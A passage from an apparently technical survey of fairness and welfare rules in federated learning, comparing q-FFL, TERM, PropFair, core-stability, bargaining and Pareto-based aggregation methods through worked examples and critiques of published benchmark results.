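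The Shakespeare result probably has little to do with fairness. At q = 0.001, a client with ten times another's loss gets only 0.2% more weight. Average training accuracy fell from 72.7% to 66.7%, so something else must have changed. Perhaps the algorithm took smaller steps and overfitted less.

Li and colleagues also compared q-FFL with agnostic (minimax) training on two tasks from Mohri and colleagues: predicting income from census records and recognising clothes.

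| Method | Doctorate | No doctorate | Shirts | Pullovers | T-shirts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg's objective | 69.9 | 83.3 | 66.0 | 84.5 | 85.9 |
| Minimax | 73.0 | 82.6 | 71.4 | 81.0 | 82.1 |
| q-FFL, smaller q | 74.1 | 82.7 | 74.2 | 78.9 | 80.4 |
| q-FFL, larger q | 74.4 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 77.9 | 78.7 |

q-FFL does better for the worst-off group than the method designed to protect it. If both methods had reached their optimum, this could not happen for training losses, though it can for test accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that the minimax objective is harder to optimise because it isn't smooth: its gradient jumps whenever a different client becomes the worst off. The minimax figures for the worst-off groups also vary by 2.2 and 4.2 points between runs, so the advantage is uncertain. On the census data the smaller q was 0.01, which again barely changes the weights, and the exponent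 can hardly explain a gain of four points.

Newer results for q-FFL are less encouraging. *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* reports a test on handwritten characters in which q-FFL, with q between 1 and 5, reached 83.9% to 84.6% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for FedAvg, and did not make the clients' regrets more equal. q-FFL is still a common starting point, and *FUSE* (2026) adds screening against hostile clients to it.

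### Bending losses and bending utilities

Li and colleagues took the idea for q-FFL from α-fairness, which network engineers use to divide bandwidth among users. If user i gets utility u_i, the α-fair division maximises the sum of

u_i^(1−α)/(1−α), or log u_i when α = 1.

This gives the utilitarian rule at α = 0, the Nash rule at α = 1, and the egalitarian rule as α grows without limit. (This α is unrelated to the tilt.) The more utility a user has, the less each further unit counts. q-FFL replaces utility with loss and α with −q, then minimises instead of maximising. Zhang and colleagues therefore call it an analogy of α-fairness.

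The two families agree at the extremes but can differ in between. Suppose two clients count equally, with error rate as the loss and accuracy as the utility.

| Error rates under the uneven model | Error rates under the even model | q-FFL with q = 1 selects | Nash rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 30% | 20% and 20% | even | uneven |
| 60% and 95% | 80% and 80% | uneven | even |

q-FFL insists on equality when both clients are well served and tolerates inequality when both are badly served. The Nash rule does the opposite. The reason is how fast a client's weight grows with its loss. For each small unit of additional loss, the weight grows by a proportion q/F under q-FFL, which is largest near perfection, and by 1/(M − F) under the Nash rule, which is largest near the point where utility runs out. Under TERM the proportion is α everywhere. Someone who cares most about preventing disastrous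 service should probably prefer the Nash rule's pattern to q-FFL's.

No value of q turns q-FFL into the Nash rule. Setting q = −1 to match α = 1 would mean minimising Σ p_i log F_i, and Zhang and colleagues point out that this rewards inequality. For example, losses of 1/3 and 2/3 have a smaller product than losses of 1/2 and 1/2.

In *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, Cousins (2021) accepts the mismatch and defends working with losses. Most welfare functions require nonnegative utilities, but squared error and cross-entropy have no upper limit, so there is no neutral level of loss at which to set utility to zero. Cousins instead applies the usual welfare axioms to harm and calls the resulting measure malfare. If utility is defined as negative loss, minimising malfare is equivalent to maximising welfare only for the utilitarian and egalitarian rules.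 Malfare is also easier to estimate from samples than the Nash product, which is very sensitive to utilities near zero. This is a good reason to avoid an arbitrary M, but it leaves open whether inequality matters more among well-served clients or badly served ones.

### Who sets the exponent

In these experiments, Li and colleagues tried nine values of q on held-out data and chose the one that most reduced the variance in accuracy across clients while keeping average accuracy within 1% of FedAvg's. Average accuracy is therefore nearly unchanged in their results partly because of how they selected q. This selection procedure is itself a welfare rule that gives average accuracy priority over equality.

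The limit on the average matters because a server that chose q by variance alone would have levelled down, making accuracy more equal without raising it for the worst-served clients. On the synthetic data, raising q from 1 to 5 reduced the variance from 472 to 369, but average accuracy fell from 79.0% to 67.2%. Accuracy fell from 31.1% to 30.0% for the worst-served tenth of clients and from 100% to 94.3% for the best-served tenth.

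A client can learn very little from the value of q or the tilt alone. The selected values of q ranged from 0.001 to 5, and Li, Beirami and colleagues searched for tilts between 0.1 and 200. A hospital asked to agree to q = 1 could not judge its effect without seeing the resulting losses.

In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) make this easier for decision-makers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards and different people have different rewards. They build a small portfolio of policies so that, for every generalised mean of utilities from the egalitarian to the utilitarian, some policy achieves at least a set fraction of the best possible value. For a health programme, three policies were enough for a fraction of 0.6, and staff could compare how each one treated people of different ages and levels of education. A federated server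 could do the same with a few values of q, though it would have to train several models. Somebody would still have to choose among them, but could do so by comparing their outcomes.

Li and colleagues let each client pick the model that worked best on its own held-out data. On the vehicle data, this raised average accuracy to 88.5%, with 70.0% for the worst-served tenth of clients and 95.8% for the best-served tenth. But the clients then no longer share one model, so this approach avoids part of the conflict between them.

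The tilt can also be negative, which gives less weight to large losses, on the assumption that they come from bad data. With α = −0.1, the three-client model moves to x = 0.65, almost exactly where it would be if client C were left out. In a simulation by Li, Beirami and colleagues, 80 of 100 people labelling photographs answered at random, and a tilt of −2 did as well as removing those 80 by hand. A large loss can come from a neglected client or a corrupted one, and the loss alone isn't enough to tell which.

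They also combine a negative tilt over individual examples with a positive tilt over groups. On a dataset with one rare class and 30% of the labels shuffled, this raised accuracy on the rare class from 24.0% to 77.8%, and overall accuracy from 83.1% to 90.0%. The same combination could protect small clients without fitting the model to their mislabelled examples.

### Weights with a memory

Hahn, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Pursuing Overall Welfare in Federated Learning through Sequential Decision Making*, treat the weights as a decision that the server makes again each round. They show that the existing rules share one update,

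new weight of i ∝ old weight of i × exp(r_i/η),

where r_i is a signal from client i and η controls how strongly the server responds. The signal is zero for FedAvg, q log F_i for q-FFL with η = 1, and F_i for TERM with η = 1/α.

They object that the "old weight" in these rules is always n_i/n, so the server discards what it learned in earlier rounds. They also object that the response strength is fixed and arbitrary. Information from earlier rounds is useful because each round gives the server at most one loss per client, which is little to set the weights with. The first objection doesn't apply to Mohri and colleagues' own algorithm, which carries its weights over from one round to the next.

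Hahn and colleagues' method, AAggFF, divides each loss by the round's average, maps the result into a fixed range so that one extreme loss cannot dominate, and sets the weights from the whole history. When only some phones report, it fills in the missing signals from the average of those that did and corrects for the sampling. Hahn and colleagues prove that the weights do almost as well over time as the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight. With K clients and T rounds, the total shortfall grows as K log T in the version for organisations and as √(T log K) in the version for phones. The score used in this proof rewards placing weight on clients with high losses, so the guarantee covers how well the server finds badly served clients, not how well the model eventually serves them.

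The largest gain was on skin lesion images from six clients, where an answer counted as right if the correct class was among the model's top five guesses.

| Method | Average (%) | Worst client (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| Minimax | 87.4 | 68.2 |
| q-FedAvg | 41.6 | 20.4 |
| TERM | 87.9 | 77.3 |
| AAggFF | 89.8 | 85.2 |

q-FedAvg's collapse looks like a training failure rather than a result of making the model fairer, since every group of clients did far worse than under FedAvg. AAggFF's other gains are smaller. Accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients rose from 7.9% to 14.5% on spoken commands from 2,005 clients, and by one percentage point on photographs of celebrities.

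With AAggFF, the engineer doesn't have to choose q, but the method still involves a welfare judgement. Hahn and colleagues describe their overall objective as an approximation of the minimax problem, so a preference for the worst-off clients is built into the method.

### Four theories of justice from one formula

*Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* starts from the reasons clients differ. In two cases taken from Donahue and Kleinberg, hospitals with unequal funding get equal accuracy, and hospitals that made unequal efforts get the accuracy they deserve. The paper adds two more. If a rural hospital has too few patients to train a good model, its partners might give priority to the least advantaged, as in Rawls's difference principle. If each region sees different tumours, the partners might aim for the highest overall accuracy.

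The paper's method, UDJ-FL, covers all four by changing the exponent on each loss and adding a weight based on v_i, the average uncertainty in client i's data. v_i is meant to capture the unpredictability that would remain however much a model learned. Each client estimates it by training a model using only its own data and measuring how spread out the predictions are.

Using v_i as a measure of disadvantage gives odd results in the earlier coin example. Client 1's data are all one class, so v_1 = 0, while client 2's coin has v_2 = 0.693. The egalitarian objective, Σ v_i F_i, gives all the weight to client 2 and selects the same model as minimax loss. The utilitarian objective, Σ F_i/v_i, gives all the weight to client 1. The model then assigns class 0 zero probability, so client 2's loss is infinite. An ordinary utilitarian sum would not give a client less weight because its data are noisy.

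The paper tested UDJ-FL with five clients, on handwritten digits and on traffic signs, and gave each client a different share of ambiguous images. The client with the largest share counts as the least advantaged.

| Method | Digits, overall (%) | Digits, least advantaged (%) | Signs, overall (%) | Signs, least advantaged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 93.8 | 87.3 | 97.7 | 93.6 |
| Minimax | 91.0 | 91.2 | 97.0 | 95.7 |
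| UDJ-FL, utilitarian | 93.0 | 84.6 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| UDJ-FL, egalitarian | 92.4 | 90.1 | 98.0 | 97.9 |
| UDJ-FL, Rawlsian | 90.4 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 87.5 |
| UDJ-FL, desert | 88.2 | 64.7 | 89.4 | 46.3 |

The Rawlsian setting, which minimises Σ v_i F_i^6, leaves the least advantaged client worse off than FedAvg does on both datasets. The paper nevertheless counts it as a success, because it measures Rawlsian fairness by comparing the change in that client's accuracy with the average change for the others. On the traffic signs, the least advantaged client lost 6 points and the others lost about 14. Rawls's principle allows only inequalities that help the least advantaged, and by that standard FedAvg, minimax training and the egalitarian setting were all better.

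## Which merged model would no group of clients want to leave?

A hospital or a firm can usually leave the federation and train alone or with a few partners, which limits what the server can require of it. The rules so far don't include this limit because they are based on the assumption that clients accept whatever model the server selects.

In the three-client example, each client's loss is zero at its own target, so a client that could reach its target alone would have no reason to join. Suppose instead that no client has enough data to reach its target, and that training alone would leave A with a loss of 3, B with 5 and C with 30. A then gains from joining only if x is below 2.45, and C only if x is above 2.25. B accepts any x between those values. C leaves under FedAvg's model, x = 1.6, which gives it a loss of 35.28, and A leaves under the minimax model, x = 5, which gives it a loss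 of 12.5.

### Nash's bargaining solution

John Nash studied this kind of problem in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Several parties can agree on one of many outcomes. If they don't agree, each party i gets a fallback utility d_i, and these utilities together form the disagreement point. Nash derived his solution from four axioms.

1. **Pareto optimality.** The outcome lies on the Pareto frontier.
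2. **Symmetry.** Parties in interchangeable positions gain equally.
3. **Scale invariance.** Changing the zero or the unit of one party's utility doesn't change the outcome.
4. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If outcomes that the parties would not have chosen become unavailable, they still choose the same one.

When the attainable utilities form a convex set and some outcome benefits everyone, exactly one rule satisfies all four: maximise the product of the gains, Π (u_i − d_i). (Zhang and colleagues list monotonicity as the fourth axiom, but that property usually characterises a different rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.)

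The third axiom means the server doesn't have to decide whether a unit of loss matters as much to one hospital as to another, as it must under the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. If C measures its loss in units a tenth the size, its gain becomes ten times as large under every model. The product then grows by the same factor for every model, so their ranking stays the same.

Using the data weights as exponents gives up symmetry but keeps the other axioms. With the outside options above, the server then maximises

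0.6 log(3 − F_A) + 0.3 log(5 − F_B) + 0.1 log(30 − F_C),

which gives x = 2.28. Equal weights give 2.35. The weights matter little here because the outside options leave so little room.

The bargain depends heavily on the clients' outside options. If C could reach a loss of 29 alone instead of 30, it would leave any model below x = 2.38, so the bargain would have to move towards C's target even though C's needs had not changed. Among hospitals, a rule like this favours those with good alternatives, often the ones that already have the most data.

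### Proportional fairness

Maximising a product has a second interpretation, in terms of percentage gains and losses. Set every d_i to zero for simplicity, let w* be the model that maximises Σ p_i log u_i, and let w be any other model. Suppose the server moves a small fraction t of the way from w* to w. If the utilities are concave, client i's utility becomes at least

u_i(w*) + t (u_i(w) − u_i(w*)).

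At t = 0, the weighted sum of the logarithms of these quantities changes at the rate

Σ p_i (u_i(w) − u_i(w*)) / u_i(w*).

If this were positive, a small enough move would raise the objective, and w* would not be the maximum. So it must be zero or negative for every w. Each term is a client's relative change in utility, so no other model gives the clients a positive average relative gain. This property is called proportional fairness, and Frank Kelly introduced it in the 1990s for sharing capacity in communication networks.

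With utilities of 50 − F_i and data weights, the best x in the three-client example is 2.48. Moving from 2.48 to FedAvg's 1.6 raises A's utility by 3.8% and B's by less than 0.1% but lowers C's by 32%, for a weighted average change of −0.9%. Moving from 2.48 to the minimax model's 5 raises C's utility by 73% but lowers A's by 20% and B's by 9%, for a weighted average change of −7.4%.

The argument fails without concave utilities, because a model partway between two others can be worse for every client than either. A model with the highest product of utilities may still exist, but Zhang and colleagues note that there may be no proportionally fair model.

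### What M does in PropFair

PropFair, Zhang and colleagues' method, maximises Σ p_i log(M − F_i). It needs only a small change to FedAvg, in which each client replaces the batch loss ℓ with −log(M − ℓ) during local training. The gradient becomes ∇ℓ/(M − ℓ), so a client takes larger steps when its loss is closer to M.

A client whose loss equals M has zero utility, which makes the product zero, so the rule avoids that outcome even when doing so makes the other clients much worse off. The three-client example shows how much the result depends on the value of M.

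| M | x | A's loss | C's loss | C's effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.07 | 8.3 | 17.6 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 2.48 | 3.1 | 28.3 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 1.76 | 1.5 | 33.9 | 0.12 |
| Very large | 1.60 | 1.3 | 35.3 | 0.10 |

When M is much larger than the losses, log(M − F_i) is approximately log M − F_i/M. Maximising the weighted sum of these is the same as minimising Σ p_i F_i, which is FedAvg's objective. As M falls towards 12.5, the range of models that give every client a positive utility shrinks towards the minimax model at x = 5. M therefore has much the same effect as the exponent or tilt in the generalised-mean family, and someone must likewise choose its value.

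A number chosen this way probably shouldn't be called a disagreement point. In Nash's theory, d_i is what client i would get without an agreement, and it differs between clients. Suppose the outside options are 3, 5 and 30. Under PropFair with M = 50, A would leave because its loss is 3.08, slightly more than the 3 it would have alone. With M = 200, C would leave. M = 60 gives x = 2.29, which every client accepts, but nothing in the method leads the server to choose M = 60. Using the same M for every client also gives up scale invariance. If C reported its loss in units a tenth the size, its loss at x = 2.48 would be 283, far above an M of 50.

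Zhang and colleagues mention a more principled candidate from the literature on multi-objective optimisation, the nadir point. It sets each client's M_i to the largest loss that client would have under any other client's favourite model. For A, B and C these values are 50, 32 and 50, which give x = 2.44. Zero then marks how badly a client could fare if another client chose the model, not how it would fare if it left. To compute the nadir point, the server would also have to train a separate model for every client.

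In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues instead tried M = 2, 3, 4 and 5 and kept whichever performed best, which was 5 on one dataset and 2 on the other three. These values are low. A model that guesses evenly among 100 classes has a cross-entropy of 4.6, so with M = 2 every client starts with a negative utility, which has no logarithm. PropFair therefore replaces the logarithm with a straight line once a batch's loss exceeds M − 0.2. For those batches, Zhang and colleagues also multiply the step size by 0.2/M, so with M = 2, a batch with a loss just below 1.8 produces a step ten times as large as one with a loss just above it. The worst batches thus get no more weight than a batch with zero loss. This probably stabilises training, but the Nash rule gives more weight to batches with higher losses.

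### How PropFair compares with other rules

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on three collections of photographs and on lines from Shakespeare. They divided the photographs unevenly by class among 10 clients (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) or 20 (TinyImageNet), and treated each of 20 Shakespeare speaking roles as a client. All clients took part in every round. Each cell gives the mean accuracy over clients and then the worst-10% accuracy, in percent. The worst 10% is only one or two clients.

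| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 63.6 / 53.5 | 29.9 / 25.3 | 16.1 / 11.8 | 50.5 / 48.3 |
| Minimax | 64.3 / 56.2 | 30.3 / 25.5 | 16.4 / 12.3 | 52.5 / 50.1 |
| q-FFL | 57.3 / 47.3 | 28.5 / 23.3 | 18.8 / 13.1 | 50.7 / 48.8 |
| TERM | 63.8 / 56.2 | 30.4 / 26.5 | 16.4 / 11.6 | 50.9 / 48.5 |
| PropFair | 64.8 / 58.1 | 31.8 / 28.9 | 18.0 / 13.5 | 52.3 / 49.8 |

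PropFair does best for the worst-served clients on all three image datasets and comes close to the best on Shakespeare. It also has a higher mean than FedAvg on every dataset, so part of its advantage must come from how well the methods train. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the best step size for FedAvg was the smallest one that Zhang and colleagues tried, so a smaller one might have narrowed the gap.

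They also tested proportional fairness directly, using each client's test accuracy as its utility. On CIFAR-10, switching from PropFair's model to another method's model changed accuracy by a weighted average of −2.21% for FedAvg, −1.32% for minimax training, −12.95% for q-FFL and −1.79% for TERM. All four averages are negative, as proportional fairness requires, but the definition covers every possible model, not just these four.

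A harder test on CIFAR-100 started with PropFair's model and continued training it with each of the other methods. The average relative change was negative for three of them and +0.05% for minimax training. Fine-tuning the other methods' models with PropFair gave average gains of 9% to 14%. These gains are larger than the difference between separately trained models (PropFair's mean accuracy is about 6% higher than FedAvg's in relative terms), so some of the gain probably comes from the additional training.

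Minimax training gives the worst-served clients the highest accuracy on only one dataset, Shakespeare. Zhang and colleagues attribute its weaker results elsewhere to small samples and give an example. Two clients draw from the same population, in which a simple rule classifies 90% of cases correctly. By bad luck, all four of one client's examples are exceptions to the rule. Any model that fits one client's examples then fails on the other's, so minimax training produces a model with 50% error on both, and its error on new data can also be 50% instead of 10%. They argue that PropFair avoids the problem because a client with few examples has a small weight p_i. That is true when the unlucky client has much less data than the others, but both clients in their example have four data points, so the weights wouldn't help. The comparison may also have disadvantaged minimax training, because Zhang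 and colleagues tuned the other methods' fairness parameters but left the adversary's step size at a default value.

The poor results for q-FFL conflict with those of its inventors, Li and colleagues, who reported that it reduced the variance in accuracy between clients by 45% on average without lowering mean accuracy. In the newer benchmark, it does worse than FedAvg on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by both measures. The welfare rule can hardly be responsible, because the best exponent on every dataset was the smallest one tried, q = 0.1, at which a client with twice another's loss gets only 7% more weight. Even the best-served client on CIFAR-10 lost almost six points. The more likely cause is the q-FedAvg algorithm, which sets its step sizes with a heuristic. Zhang and colleagues found that it often diverged at q = 5. The benchmark is therefore evidence against that algorithm on larger networks,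 but provides little evidence about the objective.

### Stability against coalitions

Nash's bargain has only two endings, agreement among everyone or no agreement at all. A federation can also split, with some clients leaving together to train their own model. Cooperative game theory calls an outcome core-stable if no group of participants could do better by breaking away. Ray Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, adapted the idea to federated learning with one modification. A model w is core-stable in their sense if there is no coalition S of the n clients and no other model w′ such that

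(|S|/n) · u_i(w′) ≥ u_i(w) for every client i in S,

with a strict inequality for at least one of them.

The factor |S|/n multiplies the utility that a coalition's members would get from another model by the coalition's share of the clients. Half the clients can therefore object only if another model would at least double the utility of each, and a single client can object only if it gets less than 1/n of its best possible utility. The factor is 1 for the coalition of all clients, so a core-stable model is also Pareto-optimal.

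The model with the highest Nash product is core-stable when utilities are concave, and the proof is short. With equal weights, proportional fairness means that

Σ u_i(w′) / u_i(w*) ≤ n for every model w′.

If a coalition S objected to w*, each member's ratio would be at least n/|S|, and one member's would be higher. The members' ratios would then add up to more than n. The other clients' ratios can't be negative, so the total for all clients would also exceed n, which is impossible.

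CoreFed, the method of Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, therefore maximises the same product as PropFair, usually with equal client weights. The server weights each client's update by 1/(M_i − F_i). Ray Chaudhury and colleagues also cover unequal client weights w_i, where a coalition's discount is its share of the total weight.

Some discount is necessary for a general guarantee. Suppose n clients share a model whose parameters c_1, …, c_n are non-negative and sum to one, and client i's utility is c_i. Each client would get utility 1 from its favourite model, but any shared model gives at least one client 1/n or less, so without the discount some client would always object.

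The discount makes sense for a public budget, where a tenth of the citizens control a tenth of the money. It doesn't describe a hospital leaving a federation, because the hospital keeps all its own data and gets the full benefit of whatever model it can train. It may therefore leave for an improvement of a few percent.

The guarantee also depends on M. In the three-client example with M = 50, C's best utility is 50, so C can object if its utility is below 16.7, which means a loss above 33.3. C can therefore object to FedAvg's model. With M = 200, every utility on the frontier is at least 150, while the threshold for a pair of clients is at most two thirds of 200, or about 133. No coalition smaller than all three can object, and every x from 0 to 10 is core-stable. If clients are weighted by their data, C cannot object to FedAvg's model at either value of M.

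Ray Chaudhury and colleagues argue that core-stable models are robust to clients with poor data. In their example, the third of three clients has a very high loss under any model. Suppose one model gives losses of 0.01, 0.01 and 10, and another gives 0.1, 0.1 and 9. The second has the lower average and maximum, but it multiplies two clients' losses by ten to reduce the third's by a tenth, and the researchers consider the first fairer. However, the Nash product depends on ratios of utilities, not losses, and maximizing it also selects the second model for every common M above 10.

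Their experiments also support this. The table gives utilities for three clients in three of their comparisons. In the last comparison, the first client's photographs have no added noise, the second's have some, and the third's have the most.

| Task | FedAvg | CoreFed |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.34, 0.29, 0.92 | 0.36, 0.41, 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 0.25, 3.25, 3.46 | 1.63, 3.17, 3.32 |
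| CIFAR-10 with added noise | 3.28, 3.30, 1.42 | 3.26, 3.27, 1.95 |

CoreFed helps the client with the noisiest data and slightly hurts the other two. In the second row, the worst-off client gains far more than the others lose. The utility ratios add up to less than n in every comparison, but the only alternative compared was FedAvg's model. No coalition trained a model of its own, so the experiments do not test whether anyone would want to leave. The theory also requires M to exceed the worst possible loss, but M was 1.0 for the handwritten digits, where guessing evenly among the ten digits gives a loss of 2.3.

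For deep networks the guarantee mostly disappears, because the proof relies on concave utilities. Suppose, for example, that only two models are available. The first gives two clients utilities of 1 and 0.35, and the second gives them 0.4 and 0.8. The first has the higher product of utilities, but the second client objects to it, since half of 0.8 is more than 0.35. The first client objects to the second model, since half of 1 is more than 0.4, so neither model is core-stable. With concave utilities, some model in between would have satisfied both clients.

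Ray Chaudhury and colleagues prove a local version of the guarantee for smooth networks. If training has nearly converged, no coalition would object in favour of a model within a certain distance of the current one in parameter space, provided that the required gain is also multiplied by some k greater than 1. At an exact stationary point, this distance shrinks to zero as k approaches 1. A coalition that left and trained its own network from scratch would probably end up far outside this distance, so the guarantee doesn't cover the case that matters most to a server operator worried about departures.

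### When clients would rather train alone

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, apply no discount: a coalition leaves if its members would have lower errors on their own. They use the mean-estimation setting described earlier, where μ_e is the variance of the noise and σ² that of the true means. If K clients have n samples each, the expected error of each under the shared model is

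(1/K) · μ_e/n + (1 − 1/K) · σ².

A client's error under federation is a weighted average of μ_e/n, its error from training alone on n samples, and σ², the disagreement between clients. Each additional client moves this average towards σ². Federating therefore helps when n is below μ_e/σ² and hurts when n is above it, regardless of how many others join. With μ_e = 10 and σ² = 1, the threshold is 10 samples. If three clients with 5 samples each federate, their errors fall from 2 to 1.33. With 25 samples each, their errors double from 0.4 to 0.8.

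With unequal clients, preferences diverge. Here two clients have 5 samples and one has 25.

| Who trains together | Small clients' errors | Large client's error |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.00, 2.00 | 0.40 |
| The two small clients | 1.50, 1.50 | 0.40 |
| One small client and the large one | 2.00, 1.72 | 0.39 |
| All three | 1.55, 1.55 | 0.41 |

The large client would prefer exactly one small partner, but the small clients prefer each other. The only stable arrangement pairs the small clients and leaves the large one alone. A model shared by all three is narrowly unstable, because the small clients would reduce their errors by about 3% by leaving together. Under the discounted definition, an objection by two of the three clients would count only if leaving raised their utilities by half.

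Donahue and Kleinberg prove that a model shared by everyone is core-stable, meaning no group of clients would want to leave it, if clients come in at most two sizes and none has more than μ_e/σ² samples. If all clients have more than μ_e/σ² samples, each trains alone. If small clients have fewer and large clients have more, clients can always be grouped so that no single client gains by moving to a group that would accept it, although several clients may still want to break away together.

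Departures need not harm the federation as a whole. *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2021) measures success by total error weighted by data, as in FedAvg's objective. A client that trains alone gains from joining a group exactly when joining lowers this total. Adding clients to one group from smallest to largest, and stopping at the first that would do better alone, gives the best arrangement. In the example, this again puts the two small clients together. Stable arrangements can be worse than the best one, but by at most a factor of nine, whereas forcing everyone into one group can be worse by any factor.

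These clients know how much data they have but not how unusual they are, so they decide whether to leave based on their expected errors. A client like C, which knows that its target is far from the others', has more reason to leave than you would expect from its sample count.

### Weights chosen to keep clients

If the server has each client's requirements, it can try to set the weights to meet them. *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, May 2026) describes such a method, FedUCA, meant for organisations that accept the shared model only if it beats their own on held-out data.

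1. The server tells each client the weight that its last update received.
2. The client subtracts its own contribution from the shared model, adds it back at various weights r, and measures the accuracy of each mixture on held-out data.
3. It fits a curve −ar² + br + c to these accuracies and sends the server a, b and c, along with the lowest utility it would accept.
4. The server looks for weights that bring every client up to its minimum. If that is impossible, it minimises the sum of the squared shortfalls.

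If no client would accept the merged model, the server picks a client at random and gives it a weight it will accept. The server also keeps using the last update from clients that have dropped out.

Yashwanth and colleagues compared FedUCA with FedAvg when clients may refuse the shared model. On an uneven split of CIFAR-10, only 11% of clients took part in FedAvg on average, and accuracy was 16.6%. The first average of very different local models is poor, so clients reject it and the server has fewer updates to build the next one from. FedUCA kept 53% of clients and reached 66.9% accuracy.

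Much of this difference comes from the start of training. When all clients had to take part for the first five rounds, FedAvg reached 47.7%. With the same requirement on a more even split of CIFAR-100, it reached 48.9%, close to FedUCA's 50.2%. Across all the main experiments, FedUCA kept only 51% to 54% of clients, so it makes departures less common but doesn't find a model everyone accepts.

The role of the method's remaining component is less clear. The server computes several sets of weights instead of one and averages them using random proportions. Because the utility curves are concave, a client's utility at its average weight is at least the average of its utilities at the separate weights. Yashwanth and colleagues argue that this surplus can satisfy clients when no single set of weights could. But the averaged weights that the server applies are themselves a single set, so averaging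 can't satisfy any group of clients that no single set could.

In practice, using five sets instead of one raised participation on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 53%. But with several sets, FedUCA also requires each client's weight to average 1/N across them, where N is the number of clients, and it drops this requirement when there is only one set. When the random proportions are almost equal, the requirement gives every client a weight of almost exactly 1/N, and participation in that case was still about 49%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from treating clients nearly equally rather than from tailoring the weights to their demands.

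## What if the server fixes no weights, or does not insist on one model?

Every rule so far requires someone to choose weights, an exponent or a zero point for utility. A server can try to avoid that choice by changing the model only in ways that help every client. It can also give clients different models, so they no longer have to agree on one.

### Moving only where every client gains

Suppose two clients share a model with two parameters, and their gradients at the current model are (5, 0) and (−2, 1). If the server moves the model a small step in the direction −d, each client's loss falls at a rate equal to the dot product of d with that client's gradient. With equal weights, d is the average gradient, (1.5, 0.5), and the dot products are 7.5 and −2.5, so the step lowers the first client's loss but raises the second's.

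*FedMGDA+* (Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues, 2020) treats each client's loss as a separate objective. The server finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients, using non-negative weights that sum to one, and moves the model in the opposite direction. Here, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give (0.1, 0.7), which has a dot product of 0.5 with both gradients, so both losses initially fall at the same rate. The rates are equal because the shortest average is perpendicular to the line joining the gradients. If the shortest average is one of the gradients, the other client's loss initially falls at least as fast. FedMGDA+ also scales every gradient to length one before averaging, and it can keep the weights within a set distance of preset ones.

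Wang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning with Fair Averaging*, remove conflicts pair by pair. Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, and the method, FedFV, then replaces g₁ with

g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂,

which no longer points against g₂. Doing this for both clients gives (1, 2) and (0, 1), with an average of (0.5, 1.5). With more clients, removing one conflict can bring back another, so the order matters. FedFV deals with conflicts with the highest-loss clients last, because the final average then conflicts least with their gradients. That order is a mild preference for the worst-off.

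*FedPCD* (Irshaid, Varam and AlHajri, 2026) keeps FedAvg's direction as the default. With all directions scaled to length one, the server looks for the direction d that is closest to FedAvg's while having a dot product of at least τ, a small positive number, with every client's direction. If FedAvg's direction already meets this requirement, the server uses it.

The table shows how fast each client's loss falls when all the steps have the same length.

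| Method | First client | Second client |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 7.50 | −2.50 |
| Shortest average | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Shortest average, gradients of length one | 1.82 | 0.81 |
| FedFV | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| FedPCD, τ = 0.02 | 3.33 | 0.10 |

The last four methods all help both clients, but they divide the gain in ratios from 1:1 to 33:1, so requiring that no client loses doesn't determine which one gains most.

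### The starting point as a welfare judgement

These methods stop at a Pareto-stationary model, where some weighted average of the clients' gradients is zero. If the losses are convex, no other model is better for every client. In the three-client example, every x from 0 to 10 is Pareto-stationary, because moving right raises A's loss and moving left raises C's. If all three clients take part, the shortest-average method stays at 4 if it starts there, stops at A's target of 0 if it starts at −3, and stops at C's target of 10 if it starts at 12. No step from a point between 0 and 10 can meet FedPCD's requirement, because no step makes progress for two clients with exactly opposite gradients.

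Richer models leave more room for mutual gains, but the starting point still affects where training ends. For example, if there are only two clients, A and C, and the model has a second parameter y that both want to be zero, each loss gains a term ½y². The Pareto frontier is again every x from 0 to 10, now with y = 0. With small steps, training ends at the following values of x.

| Start (x, y) | Shortest average | Same, with C's loss multiplied by 10 | Gradients of length one |
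|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 6) | 2.00 | 0.57 | 3.16 |
| (8, 6) | 8.00 | 4.44 | 6.84 |

In the first column both losses fall by equal amounts, so the gap between them stays the same. Starting from (2, 6), A ends with a loss of 2 and C with 32, and starting from (8, 6) these losses are swapped. Multiplying C's loss by ten doesn't change which models C prefers, but it moves the result towards A, because an equal drop in measured loss is now worth a tenth as much to C. Scaling each gradient to length one removes this dependence on units and leads to another pair of models. Hu and colleagues note that, without further preferences, all Pareto-optimal models count as equally good, though A and C would each prefer some of them to others.

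Sampling clients adds another hidden choice. Hu and colleagues argue that clients have a strong incentive to join because a participant's loss can only fall, but this does not protect clients absent from the round. Suppose the server contacts a random pair each time, starting from x = 4. When it draws A and B, both gain from a move towards 2, while C's loss rises from 18 towards 32. No move benefits both clients in either of the other pairs. Training therefore ends at x = 2, the only point where no pair has a move that benefits both its clients. FedFV and FedPCD reduce this problem by storing the latest updates from clients that took part recently.

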